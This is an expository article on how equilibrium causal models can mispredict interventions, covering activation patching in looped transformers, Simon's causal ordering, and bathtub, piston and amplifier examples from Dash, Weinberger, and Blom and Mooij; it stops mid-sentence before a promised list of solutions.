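# When intervening on an equilibrium description of a neural computation gives wrong answers

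## What does it mean to patch a computation that repeats?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes one internal value while the network runs and records how the output changes. To plan these experiments, researchers often draw the network as a causal graph, with a node for each part and an arrow wherever one part feeds another. But many networks use the same part more than once in a single run, so a graph with one node per part leaves it unclear what "changing that part" means.

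Huginn-0125, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, is an example of a looped transformer. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes a text through a stack of layers. A looped transformer passes its working state through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran Huginn with two opening layers, a four-layer core repeated 16 times, and two closing layers. One run therefore involves 68 layer applications using eight distinct layers.

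Suppose a researcher draws eight nodes and asks what would happen if the core's third layer had a different output. That layer produces 16 outputs per run, one for each iteration (one pass through the core). The drawing doesn't show whether the question is about the fifth output, the last, or all 16. Software can also reduce the 16 outputs to one. Wang and Reid found that a standard tool for recording a network's internal values keeps only those from the last iteration, without warning the user.

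### Causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each one, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of others. For example, a lamp's dimmer dial D and brightness L could have the mechanisms D = 5 and L = 2D. Without an intervention, the brightness is 10.

The do-operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, represents an intervention by replacing one variable's mechanism with a constant. Under do(D = 8), the lamp's brightness rises to 16. Under do(L = 16), which might mean wiring the lamp to a battery, the lamp is just as bright but the dial stays at 5. The equations L = 2D and D = L/2 are algebraically the same, but as mechanisms they give different results when someone sets the lamp's brightness directly, so a causal model must assign each equation to a particular variable.

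In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call an intervention hard if it replaces a mechanism with a constant, and soft if it replaces the mechanism with some other rule. Changing the lamp's mechanism to L = 2D + 3 is soft because the lamp still depends on the dial.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a hard intervention that sets an activation to its value from another run of the same network. The run that supplies the value is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds two of them at some internal location and then adds the third.

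The recipient run has the input (1, 2, 3) and the output 6, and the donor run has the input (4, 5, 6) and the output 15. The experimenter copies the donor's value at the chosen location into the recipient run. If the hypothesis holds, that value stands for 4 + 5 = 9, and the recipient's output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the patch had no effect on the sum.

Researchers often score the effect as a share of the distance between the two normal outputs, here (12 − 6)/(15 − 6), or two thirds. The share can be below 0 or above 1, since a patch may push the output the wrong way or overshoot. Any patch also risks putting the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, because the donor's value may not fit the recipient's context, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes.

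In the adding network, the chosen location has one value per run, so "replace the value here" is a complete instruction. A location in a loop has a value on each pass, so we also have to specify which passes to patch.

### Writing out the loop

Let h(t) be the state after t iterations, x the input, and F the repeated block. Each iteration then computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x).

In the unrolled computation, h(0), h(1), …, h(16) are separate variables, each with its own mechanism, even though all 16 updates use the same function. The arrows in its graph run only from earlier steps to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. Wang and Reid built such a graph for Huginn by giving every application of a layer its own node.

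A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state h* that the step leaves unchanged:

h* = F(h*, x).

Some processes approach a fixed point from any starting state, while others cycle or drift. A network that stops after 16 iterations may only get close to a fixed point. An equilibrium summary is a causal model with one copy of each variable, meant to describe the settled state.

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show how an equilibrium model can be derived from an unrolled one. Bubble sort sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first sweep gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3, after which nothing changes. The unrolled model has a new row of variables for every sweep. All the later copies of the first position can be merged into a single variable whose value is a whole history: 2, 1, 1, 1, and so on. A second merge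 keeps only the number at which the history settles, which is 1. A researcher can still describe a change to the second sweep alone after the first merge, as a change to one entry in the history, but not after the second merge.

### Three interventions, one node

Let a be one component of the state, either a number or a vector, and let s be the step at which an intervention begins.

A *one-step patch* replaces a(s) with a value v and then lets the process run freely. On the unrolled graph, it is a hard intervention on one variable. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) applied it to small looped transformers that follow a chain of links from a given starting point. After a chosen iteration, they overwrote part of the state with the same part from a run with a different starting point, then let the remaining iterations finish.

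A *clamp* sets a(t) = v at every step from s onwards, which amounts to a hard intervention on many variables at once. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, give an example with wolves and rabbits. To hold the number of wolves constant, someone must keep killing the excess and releasing new wolves when there are too few. A clamp has to keep overriding the natural dynamics because they continue to push the variable away from its set value.

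A *constant push* adds the same amount c at every step from s on, so that a(t) = Fₐ(h(t−1), x) + c, where Fₐ is the part of F that computes a. This is a soft intervention, since a still depends on h(t−1) and x. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a network's internal state to shift its output in a chosen direction. This is a constant push when they add the vector at every step.

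A small example separates the three. Suppose the state has two components, with

a(t+1) = a(t)/2 + x and b(t+1) = 2a(t).

With x = 1, the process settles at a = 2 and b = 4. Once it has settled, a one-step patch of a to 6, a clamp of a at 6, and a constant push of 4 on a, each starting at step s, all make a exactly 6 at that step, but their effects on later steps differ.

| Intervention | a at step s | s+1 | s+2 | s+3 | a in the end | b in the end |
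|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step patch to 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Clamp at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Constant push of 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 20 |

The equilibrium summary of this process is A = 2x and B = 2A. It describes the settled state correctly for every input. Under do(A = 6) it yields B = 12, which is right for the clamp and wrong for the other two. (Even a clamp can defeat an accurate summary in other systems, because settling first and intervening second need not give the same model as the reverse order.)

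The effect of a one-step patch also depends on when it is made. If the network reads out b at step 16, before the process has settled again, a one-step patch at step s gives b = 4 + 8 × (1/2)^(15−s), which is 12 for s = 15, 5 for s = 12, and about 4.01 for s = 5. Trained networks show a similar dependence. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a patch at a single iteration redirected nearby later steps in a chain of reasoning, and its reach varied with the iteration patched.

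Sixteen iterations produce 16 copies of a, and there are 65,535 ways to choose one or more of them to overwrite with a 6. The equilibrium summary has only one node for a, so it represents all of these interventions as the same change.

A convention can settle what that change means. In the equilibrium models of Mooij and colleagues, do(X = ξ) means holding X at ξ from time zero onwards. Under this convention, a do-operation on a summary is always a clamp, and a one-step patch can't be expressed. A constant push isn't well defined either, because its effect depends on how the summary is written. The equations a = a/2 + x and a = 2x have the same solution, yet with x = 1, adding 4 to the right-hand side gives a = 10 in the first and a = 6 in the second.

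A researcher also can't recover the missing information from the equilibrium model, because different dynamics can lead to identical equilibrium models, as Mooij and colleagues point out. For example, the rule a(t+1) = 0.9a(t) + 0.2x also settles at 2x, but when x = 1, adding 4 at every step moves the settled value of a from 2 to 42.

Some patches change what a model does but have no effect in a summary graph with one copy of each variable. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) label the donor and recipient values in a patch by example, token position, iteration and place within the block (a token is a word or piece of a word), so one run can serve as its own donor. They state the duration of each intervention separately. They trained a small looped transformer to follow chains of relations between entities. At iteration 5 it would normally apply the sixth relation in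 the chain. When they replaced the internal state of that relation's token with the same token's state from a later iteration, the model skipped to the seventh relation in all 58 scored cases. In the summary graph, this patch replaces a node's value with that node's own value, so the predicted effect is nil. That prediction would be correct at an exact fixed point, where the earlier and later states would be the same, but the skip shows that they differed here.

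### What each kind of loop carries forward

Language models repeat computations in at least three ways that might be summarized as an equilibrium. These ways differ in what each step passes to the next.

A looped transformer carries its whole hidden state, one vector for each token position, from one iteration to the next. The model in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) has no other channel between iterations, and its context does not grow as it loops. Many designs also feed the input back in at every iteration. For instance, the rule in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) is H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)), where H(0) is the embedded input.

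In one of the two designs that Liang and colleagues studied, the input sets the starting state but is not supplied again, so each step is h(t+1) = B(h(t)). If such a block had a single fixed point that attracted every starting state, all inputs would end in the same state and the model's answer would not depend on the question. The repetition is also not always exact. Sesodia and colleagues add a learned vector that marks the iteration number, so each step differs slightly from the last.

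An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. What repeats is the form of the update. At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + G_ℓ(h(ℓ)).

The network again carries one vector per token from step to step, but unlike in the looped case, G differs from layer to layer, as its subscript indicates. Layer 11 may therefore change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged. Researchers can still treat depth as time. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) does so, and represents a patch as a disturbance inserted at one depth and one token. This is a one-step patch.

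A reasoning model writes its chain of thought, the text leading to its answer, in a loop. Each run of the network produces one token, which is added to the input for the next run. The loop therefore carries forward a growing sequence of discrete symbols, along with stored internal values for the tokens already processed. Sesodia and colleagues note that a looped transformer instead keeps its intermediate results in continuous hidden states and never has to convert them into words.

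Patching also works differently when a model reasons in writing. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) replaced the residual stream at one layer and one generation step, at the last token only, and then let the model continue writing. The patch lasts one step, but any word it changes stays in the text and influences everything the model writes afterwards. Because the text gets longer at every step, the full state can never repeat, so a fixed point has to be defined over something coarser than the text, such as the answer the model would give if it stopped at that step.

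## How can an accurate equilibrium description predict the wrong result?

In the earlier two-component example, the equilibrium summary correctly predicted the effect of a clamp, which holds a value fixed at every step. Other accurate summaries give wrong predictions even for clamps. The standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Two short equations correctly describe its settled state for every tap setting and drain size, but a causal graph built from them predicts the wrong outflow when someone holds the water at a new depth. The error begins with how modellers derive causal arrows from equations.

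### Simon's causal ordering

As the lamp example showed, an equation has no causal direction of its own. In 1953 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that the direction comes from the whole set of equations and the order in which one can solve them. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, sets out the procedure:

1. Find the smallest group of equations that fixes all of its own unknowns. If there are several such groups, take them all.
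2. Solve each group.
3. Substitute the solutions into the remaining equations.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when no equations are left.

Each substitution gives an arrow. It runs from the variable with the known value to the variables that the equation goes on to determine.

Dash illustrates this with five equations in V, W, X, Y and Z. One equation contains only X and another only V, so these two come first. Of the remaining three, one contains X, Y and Z and another only Y and Z. Neither determines a variable alone, but once X is known they determine Y and Z together, so the procedure treats Y and Z as a single cluster. The last equation then gives W from V, X and Z. The graph has an arrow from X to the cluster and arrows from V, X and Z to W.

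The procedure uses only the list of variables in each equation, not the equation's exact form. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) describes a faster, equivalent procedure that pairs each equation with one of its variables, roughly the variable the equation is solved for. A do-operation on a variable normally replaces the equation paired with that variable.

A modeller also has to decide which variables come from outside the system. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, give the example of a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer. The equation "temperature = reading" doesn't show which causes which. The arrow correctly runs from the temperature to the reading if the modeller treats the temperature as external, but it is reversed if the reading is treated as external.

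### The bathtub, before and after it settles

Let D be the depth of the water, I the inflow from the tap, O the outflow and K the size of the drain. At each step,

O(t) = K·D(t)

D(t+1) = D(t) + 0.1(I − O(t)).

The second line has the same form as an update to a transformer's residual stream, in which the new value is the old value plus an increment. With I = 6 and K = 2, an empty tub fills to a depth of 0.6, then 1.08, then about 1.46, and approaches D* = 3, where the outflow O* = 6 equals the inflow.

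This simplifies the published model, which Yumi Iwasaki and Simon used. That model also includes the water pressure at the drain, which rises with depth and drives the outflow. The simplified version keeps the feedback loop, in which deeper water drains faster and faster draining lowers the water level.

While the tub is filling, each step starts with the current depth. That depth and the drain determine the outflow, and the inflow and outflow determine how much the depth changes. So the causal arrows run from D to O, and from O to the next D.

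In 1994 Iwasaki and Simon extended causal ordering to systems like this one. They treated a variable's rate of change as a separate variable, with a special link showing that the rate accumulates into the value. To get the equilibrium model, a modeller sets the rates to zero, drops the special links and runs causal ordering again on what is left. They also allowed mixed models, in which some variables have settled and others are still changing.

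For the bathtub, settling means D(t+1) = D(t). The old depth then cancels from both sides of the update, which leaves 0 = 0.1(I − O), or O = I. The full set of equations is now

I = 6, K = 2, O = I, O = KD.

In the first round, I and K are known. In the second, O = I has only one unknown left, so O = 6. The last equation then becomes 6 = 2D, so D = 3. The equilibrium ordering therefore runs from I to O to D, with another arrow from K to D. Depth comes after outflow in this ordering, even though depth drove the outflow at every step.

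### Where the equilibrium ordering goes wrong

The new ordering correctly predicts the effects of changing the tap or the drain, even though it looks backwards. It makes errors when someone sets the depth or the outflow directly.

| Change to the settled tub | Prediction from the equilibrium ordering | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the inflow to 8 | O = 8, D = 4 | O = 8, D = 4 |
| Enlarge the drain to K = 4 | O = 6, D = 1.5 | O = 6, D = 1.5 |
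| Hold D at 5 | O = 6 | O = 10 |
| Hold O at 8 | D = 4 | D falls by 0.2 a step and never settles |

In the third row, D is held at 5. The equilibrium ordering pairs D with O = KD, so holding D fixed removes that equation and leaves O = I, which means the outflow should stay at 6. But in the real tub the drain still works, so water at a depth of 5 flows out at 2 × 5 = 10. Holding that depth requires continually adding 4 units on top of the 6 from the tap. This overrides the filling update, which is the equation that O = I came from.

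In the fourth row, suppose a pump draws out exactly 8 units regardless of the depth. In the equilibrium ordering, O is paired with O = I, so the modeller replaces that equation with O = 8 and solves 8 = 2D to get a depth of 4. But the pump actually replaces the drain equation, O = KD. The filling update still applies and changes the depth by 0.1(6 − 8) = −0.2 at every step. If the depth starts at 3, the tub is empty after 15 steps. The equations have no floor at zero, so in them D keeps falling forever.

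Both mistakes happen because depth cancels out of its own update rule at equilibrium. This leaves O = I, which doesn't contain D, so causal ordering can only pair that equation with O.

### Saying which equation an intervention replaces

Mooij argues that "set D to 5" doesn't fully specify an intervention on a system like this, and proposes writing do(f : D = 5), where f is the equation that the intervention replaces. The answers in the middle column of the table are then correct, but for different interventions from the ones we had in mind.

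We would see an outflow of 6 at a depth of 5 if someone plugged the drain, piped the tap water straight to the outlet, and kept the tub at that depth with a separate supply. This replaces the drain equation and keeps O = I. Similarly, we would see an outflow of 8 at a depth of 4 if someone swapped the tap for one that delivers 8. The pump replaces the drain equation with O = 8 but leaves O = I = 6 in place, so the equations contradict each other and have no solution. Checking whether the altered equations still have a solution can therefore reveal an intervention that prevents the system from settling.

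With pressure included, Mooij finds three ways to fix the depth:

| How to fix the depth | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the wall to that height and let the tub overflow | Outflow equals inflow | Depends on the new depth | Depends on the new depth |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow to the outlet | Drain law | Equals the inflow | Depends on the new depth |
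| Seal the tub at that height, completely full | Pressure law | Equals the inflow | Same as before |

There are nine ways to choose one of the three equations and one of the three internal variables (depth, pressure and outflow). Six give a system with a unique solution. The other three generally give no solution, and two of these fix the outflow while the inflow stays the same.

A structural causal model pairs each variable with one equation in advance, so it cannot represent this choice. In a neural network, the choice is usually clear from the code. An activation patch overwrites the output of the operation that computes the patched value, and every other operation runs as usual. If the bathtub were a network, clamping D would override the filling update and clamping O would override the drain equation, so the right-hand column of the first table would be correct in both cases.

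### Perfect adaptation

The second row of that table also leaves out a temporary rise in outflow. Suppose the tub has settled at a depth of 3 and someone doubles the drain size from 2 to 4. The depth can't change instantly, so the outflow jumps to 4 × 3 = 12. The water level then drops until the outflow matches the inflow again.

| Steps after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
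| Depth | 3 | 2.4 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| Outflow | 12 | 9.6 | 8.16 | 7.30 | 6.78 | 6 |

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) describes perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds temporarily to a lasting change and then returns to its original value. The outflow showed this pattern in the paper's simulation of a bathtub model that included water pressure.

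They found the same effect in a simple model of a viral infection. In the model, when the body starts producing more of the cells that the virus attacks, the number of infected cells changes temporarily, then returns to its earlier level. The immune response grows while the number of infected cells is above a certain level and shrinks while it is below, so the infection can settle only at that level, which doesn't depend on the supply of new cells. Some networks of chemical reactions adapt in the same way.

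Drain size has no effect on outflow in measurements of settled bathtubs. This matches the equilibrium ordering, which has no path from K to O. But water leaves through the drain at every step, so doubling the drain size doubles the outflow at first. The outflow then returns to 6 only if the depth is free to change. If someone holds D at 3, doubling the drain size raises the outflow to 12 permanently.

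Likewise, if changing a component of a network doesn't change the output the network settles to, the component may be doing nothing, or the rest of the loop may have compensated.

### When settling and intervening don't commute

Dash gives a general test for these failures. It involves two operations on a causal model M. Do(M, U = u) sets a group of variables U to chosen values, and Equilibrate(M, X) replaces the changing variable X with its settled value. A model has the equilibration-manipulation commutability property if

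Equilibrate(Do(M, U = u), X) = Do(Equilibrate(M, X), U = u)

for every choice of U and X. On the left, someone intervenes on the moving system and then waits for it to settle. This is what happens in an actual experiment. On the right, a modeller starts from the equilibrium model and intervenes on that, which Dash regards as the common practice. With the bathtub's depth held at 5, the left side gives an outflow of 10 and the right side gives 6.

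Dash's main example is a gas in a cylinder, under a movable piston with a weight on top. A heat reservoir sets the gas temperature T. Once the piston comes to rest, its height is H = kT/(Mg), where M is the mass of the weight, g is gravitational acceleration and k is a constant. A heavier weight lowers the piston, and a hotter gas raises it.

Suppose someone fixes the piston at a chosen height by pushing pins through the cylinder wall. A model with only M, T and H makes no error here, because all three variables are set from outside and there is nothing left to predict.

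The failure appears once the model also includes the gas pressure P and the upward force F on the bottom of the piston. At rest, F has to equal the weight, so the equilibrium ordering runs from M to F to P to H, with another arrow from T to H. Pinning H removes only the arrows into H, so according to this graph, doubling the weight should still double the pressure. In the real cylinder, the pins carry the extra weight and the pressure doesn't change. The pressure now depends on the temperature and the height, P = kT/H, and the force depends on the pressure, so the arrow between F and P has reversed and the weight no longer affects either of them.

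So the same physical system can pass or fail depending on how much detail the model includes. Dash finds this worrying because modellers often switch between coarse and detailed versions of a model and expect both to be usable. The level of detail also matters for the bathtub. If we substitute KD for O, the update becomes D(t+1) = D(t) + 0.1(I − KD(t)), which settles at D = I/K. Holding D at 5 can't cause an error in this version, because the model no longer has a separate outflow variable that could take the wrong value.

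Dash proves that the property must fail when two conditions hold. First, neither the equilibrium graph nor the graph of a single time step contains a cycle. Second, the settling variable directly affects another variable that affects it in return. This other variable is the outflow in the bathtub and the pressure in the cylinder. Dash lists other everyday systems that can meet both conditions, including a mass on a spring and a capacitor discharging through a resistor.

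In another theorem, Dash shows that settling a variable and intervening can be done in either order if the variable is self-regulating, meaning that its current value appears directly in the rule for its rate of change. Both variables in the earlier two-component example are self-regulating. The first rule, a(t+1) = a(t)/2 + x, changes a by x − a(t)/2, which contains a. The second rule, b(t+1) = 2a(t), changes b by 2a(t) − b(t), which contains b. That is why the summary gave the right answer for the clamp.

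A variable in a residual update is self-regulating only if it appears in the increment. Its old value is always on the right-hand side too, but that copy cancels at equilibrium. In the two-equation bathtub, the increment is 0.1(I − O), which doesn't include D. Substituting KD for O gives 0.1(I − KD), so D now appears in the increment.

### Interventions that stop a system from settling

The piston has a counterpart to the bathtub's pump. Suppose someone wants the piston as low as possible and has only the detailed equilibrium graph. In that graph, more force on the bottom of the piston raises the pressure, and more pressure lowers the piston. So the person raises a movable platform through the chamber and pushes on the piston from below. A push stronger than the weight drives the piston up and out of the cylinder. Dash points out that the error would be much harder to notice if H stood for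 the level of cancer in a group of patients and nobody knew the underlying equations.

Normally a feedback loop keeps the piston in place. If the piston rises, the gas expands, the pressure and the upward force drop, and the weight pushes the piston back down. Fixing the force breaks this loop, just as the pump breaks the bathtub's loop by making the outflow independent of the depth. Dash's general condition is that a changing variable can have a stable resting point only if it influences its own rate of change, either directly or through other variables.

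Dash uses this to show that, in every system that meets the two conditions for guaranteed failure, fixing some set of variables leaves the settling variable without a stable resting point. The equilibrium graph doesn't show this risk, because it has no cycle to represent the feedback loop.

The condition doesn't guarantee stability, however. A loop that amplifies disturbances also lets a variable influence its own rate of change, but it drives the variable away from equilibrium. Dash notes that an intervention outside the loop can also keep the system from settling. For example, replacing the weight with a large helium balloon, which acts like a negative mass, makes the piston rise indefinitely. So a graph alone can't always show whether a system will settle after an intervention, even when the graph includes the dynamics.

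### Learning the graph from settled data

So far the modeller has known the equations. Dash also tested inferring the causal graph from data with the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when it finds that the two variables are statistically independent, sometimes after controlling for other variables. It then uses the pattern of independences to direct as many of the remaining links as it can.

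The first simulation modeled the gas cylinder, with friction added so that the piston would stop bouncing. Each run began with random variation in the variables and then followed the equations until the height had almost stopped changing, or for at most 1,000 steps. Dash saved one snapshot from the start of each run and one from the end, and put the start and end snapshots in separate databases of 100 to 10,000 records. Dash ran the algorithm on 100 pairs of databases for each combination of database size and noise level.

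Snapshots from the start and the end should lead to different graphs. At the start, height and temperature determine the pressure, and pressure determines the force on the bottom of the piston. At the end, the weight determines the force, the force determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height.

In the first simulation, the algorithm found the exact equilibrium graph most often with around 2,000 records and less often with more, although on average it got less than one link wrong. Dash suspected the statistical test, because it assumes straight-line relationships and the gas law is curved. In a second simulation, which replaced the gas with a spring that follows a straight-line law, the algorithm came closer to the expected graph for each kind of snapshot as the number of records grew.

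More data from settled systems therefore leads the algorithm more reliably to the equilibrium graph, which wrongly predicts the effect of pinning the piston. Data from a pinned piston would follow the starting graph instead. Researchers disagree about whether this disqualifies the equilibrium graph as a causal model. The bathtub shows why the algorithm cannot detect the error. Across many settled tubs with different taps and drains, outflow always equals inflow and has no statistical relationship with drain size, so a method that looks for such relationships correctly omits the link from drain size (K) to outflow (O).

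The last simulation used a bathtub with pressure, in which three variables settled at different speeds: pressure was the fastest, then outflow, then depth. Dash expected four graphs in turn as the snapshots came later in the run:

| What has settled | Expected graph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No arrows |
| Pressure | Depth → pressure |
| Pressure and outflow | Depth → pressure → outflow, and drain size → outflow |
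| Everything | Inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, and drain size → pressure |

Dash took snapshots at 29 different times, from step 0 to step 2,000. For each time, Dash gave the algorithm a database of 10,000 records, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. As the snapshots got later, the algorithm recovered all four graphs in the expected order. The arrows between depth, pressure and outflow are all reversed between the third graph and the fourth.

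Only the fourth graph violates the commutability property, because it lets depth settle to equilibrium and depth isn't self-regulating in this model. Pressure and outflow are self-regulating, so letting them settle doesn't cause wrong predictions. The second and third graphs both contain equilibrium relationships and correctly predict the effects of interventions, which counts against the economist Herman Wold's older doubt that such relationships could ever be causal.

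Weinberger argues in *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models* that many causal models that seem timeless hold only at a particular timescale. The list of external causes can also change with the timescale, as Weinberger points out in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*. For example, no other variable in the model affects depth in the bathtub's first three graphs, but every other variable does in the fourth.

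For snapshots between steps 20 and 750, the algorithm didn't exactly recover any of the four graphs in any of the 50 repeats, probably because some variables were only partly settled. The same could be true of looped networks that stop after a fixed number of iterations.

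## Does this make equilibrium models unfit for causal claims?

The graph of a settled bathtub gives the right effect for changing the tap or drain, but the wrong effect for clamping the depth. Researchers disagree about whether the graph counts as a causal model. Dash thinks the error disqualifies it. *Intervening and Letting Go* (Weinberger, 2021) defends it as a correct model of a tub that nobody is holding at a set depth. Blom and colleagues argue that the equilibrium equations are sound and that the error comes from drawing a graph that leaves the equations out.

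### The Manipulation Postulate

In 2001 Dash and Marek Druzdzel stated a rule called the Manipulation Postulate. Under this rule, manipulating a variable in a causal graph may remove arrows into that variable, but it must leave all other arrows in place and add no new ones.

The gas cylinder breaks this rule. Pinning the piston removes the arrows from pressure and temperature to the gas's volume, as the rule allows. But volume and temperature now determine the pressure, so the graph needs two new arrows.

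The case for the postulate rests on what causal models are for. As Dash explains, a causal model saves its user from storing a separate list of actions and their results, because the do-operation derives each result from the graph. Much of that benefit is lost if the user also needs to know which results to ignore. Missing arrows matter too, because fixing the volume shouldn't change the pressure if no path leads from volume to pressure.

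### Which models have to fail

Dash's theorems identify one class of models in which settling and intervening can't commute and another in which they can. The difference depends on which equation determines each variable.

While a system is still changing, a variable gets its value by accumulating its rate of change. Once the system settles, the rate is zero and the equilibrium model drops both the rate and the accumulation rule, so another equation must determine the variable's value. If the variable regulates itself, it appears in the equation for its own rate. That equation can then determine its value, while every other variable keeps the equation it had and no causal arrows reverse.

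If a variable is missing from its own rate equation, the equilibrium model has to determine it using the equation of a variable it influences in the running system. That second variable then needs a new equation, and the arrow between the two reverses. If someone holds the first variable fixed in the running system, the arrow keeps its original direction. The graph therefore depends on whether one intervenes before or after deriving the equilibrium model.

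One of Dash's examples is an inverting amplifier, a circuit that adjusts its output voltage until the voltages at its two input terminals match. Suppose the positive terminal is at 0 volts and the input signal is 1 volt. With two equal resistors, the negative terminal's voltage is the average of the signal and the output, so the circuit settles with the output at −1 volt and the negative terminal at 0.

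In the equilibrium graph, the requirement that the terminals match determines the negative terminal's voltage, and that voltage and the signal determine the output. The graph therefore predicts that holding the output at 3 volts leaves the negative terminal at 0 volts. In the real circuit, the negative terminal moves to (1 + 3)/2 = 2 volts.

Dash argues that such failures are common. They occur whenever a modeller draws a feedback loop as a single chain that runs from a variable, through at least one other variable, to the first variable's rate of change. Allowing for unmeasured variables doesn't solve the problem. In one of Dash's examples, a discovery algorithm designed for hidden causes would still lead to the wrong conclusion about a manipulation.

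The theorem on guaranteed failure doesn't cover equilibrium graphs with cycles, although some of those fail too. Dash conjectured that a variable's settling always causes a failure when the variable has other variables in its feedback loop and isn't self-regulating, but had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Self-regulation also doesn't guarantee that a variable will settle. The size of a growing population appears in its own rate equation, but a larger population speeds up growth instead of damping it.

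Dash concludes that researchers should try to learn dynamic models instead of equilibrium ones. The best reply is that the postulate rules out a whole model for errors about some of its variables, even if the model's other predictions are correct.

### Holding and letting go

Weinberger develops this reply by comparing the pinned piston with the free one. Suppose pressure times volume equals temperature, in suitable units, and the gas starts at temperature 12, pressure 4 and volume 3. If someone heats it to 24 with the pins in, the volume stays at 3 and the pressure rises to 8. With the pins out, the weight keeps the pressure at 4 and the gas expands to a volume of 6.

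Each cylinder has its own correct graph, but neither graph can predict what happens after someone converts its cylinder into the other by inserting or removing the pins. The postulate rules out only the free-piston graph, because inserting a pin counts as a do-operation and removing one doesn't. Weinberger calls removing a pin "letting go" and considers this difference an accident of the formalism. Dynamic models do have an operation for letting go, called equilibration.

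Weinberger also rejects the demand that settling and intervening commute. Dash describes a manipulation as a shock that knocks a system out of equilibrium, but the do-operation in Dash's dynamic models holds a variable fixed indefinitely, which brings the system to a new equilibrium. Weinberger sees no reason why this equilibrium should have the same causal graph as the one the system reaches without intervention.

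This defence works only if the free-piston graph is right about its own system, and the graph's arrow from pressure to volume is open to doubt. Adding weight is the obvious way to change the pressure, but while the piston is moving, the weight changes the pressure by changing the volume. Weinberger concedes that no physical action indisputably counts as an intervention on pressure, so he argues for the arrow indirectly. The weight fixes the equilibrium pressure regardless of temperature, but changing the temperature still changes the volume at that pressure. He concludes that temperature must be changing how volume depends on pressure, which makes volume the effect.

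### Predicting a clamp from a let-go model

Suppose an engineer has only the free-piston graph and wants to know the pressure after pinning the piston at a volume of 2, with the temperature at 12. The do-operation cuts the arrows into volume and leaves the pressure at 4, but the actual pressure is 12/2 = 6.

Weinberger's argument doesn't help the engineer get the right number. Weinberger explains that the graph describes a different system, but the engineer can't tell from the graph that they shouldn't intervene on volume. Weinberger acknowledges this practical limitation and recommends using a dynamic model to identify such variables. For someone who needs to predict the effect of a clamp, this is close to Dash's advice.

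The two graphs also differ more in practice than Weinberger's argument suggests. The pinned graph has no operation for removing a pin, so an engineer who has only that graph gets no prediction. With only the free-piston graph, the engineer can predict the effect of pinning the piston, but the prediction will be wrong and nothing in the graph will show that. This difference may not matter when judging whether each graph describes its own system, but it matters to someone about to act, who is safer with no prediction than with a wrong one.

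Researchers who patch neural networks can face the same problem. An equilibrium summary fitted to ordinary runs is a let-go model, because nobody held any internal value fixed during those runs. It may correctly predict the effect of a new input and still be wrong about the effect of clamping an internal value.

### Keeping track of the equations

Blom and colleagues locate the error more precisely. In the simple bathtub, the filling rule becomes I = O (inflow equals outflow) at equilibrium. Suppose the modeller keeps a label showing that this equation came from the rule for depth.

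Clamping the depth at 5 then replaces that equation but keeps the drain equation, O = KD, which gives the correct outflow of 10. Clamping the running system first and then letting it settle gives the same equations. So for labelled equations, settling commutes with *perfect interventions*, which replace a variable's equation with a constant value.

The trouble starts when the modeller draws a graph with variables alone. Blom and colleagues distinguish two graphs that researchers often treat as one:

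- The *causal ordering graph* has nodes for both equations and variables. It groups each equation, or set of equations, with the variables it determines at equilibrium. Arrows run from a variable to the other groups whose equations contain it.
- The *Markov ordering graph* drops the equations and keeps only arrows between variables. It shows which variables should be statistically independent, sometimes after controlling for others.

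The fuller bathtub model includes water pressure P, which equals gravity g times depth when the other constants are 1. Each of its three internal equations determines a different variable at equilibrium from the one it governs while the tub is filling:

| Equation | Governs in the running tub | Determines at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Filling rule, I = O | Depth | Outflow |
| Drain law, O = KP | Outflow | Pressure |
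| Pressure law, P = gD | Pressure | Depth |

The Markov ordering graph is inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with another arrow from drain size to pressure. Without the equations, this graph can't show what changing a mechanism would do. For example, moving the tub to the moon changes the pressure law. The causal ordering graph groups that law with depth, and no arrows lead from depth to anything else, so only the depth should change. This is correct because the outflow still has to match the inflow, which requires the same pressure as before. In the moon's weaker gravity, the water has to be about six times as deep to produce that pressure.

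Blom and colleagues also solve the equations for several perfect interventions. With an inflow of 6, a drain size of 2 and the remaining constants set to 1, their solutions are:

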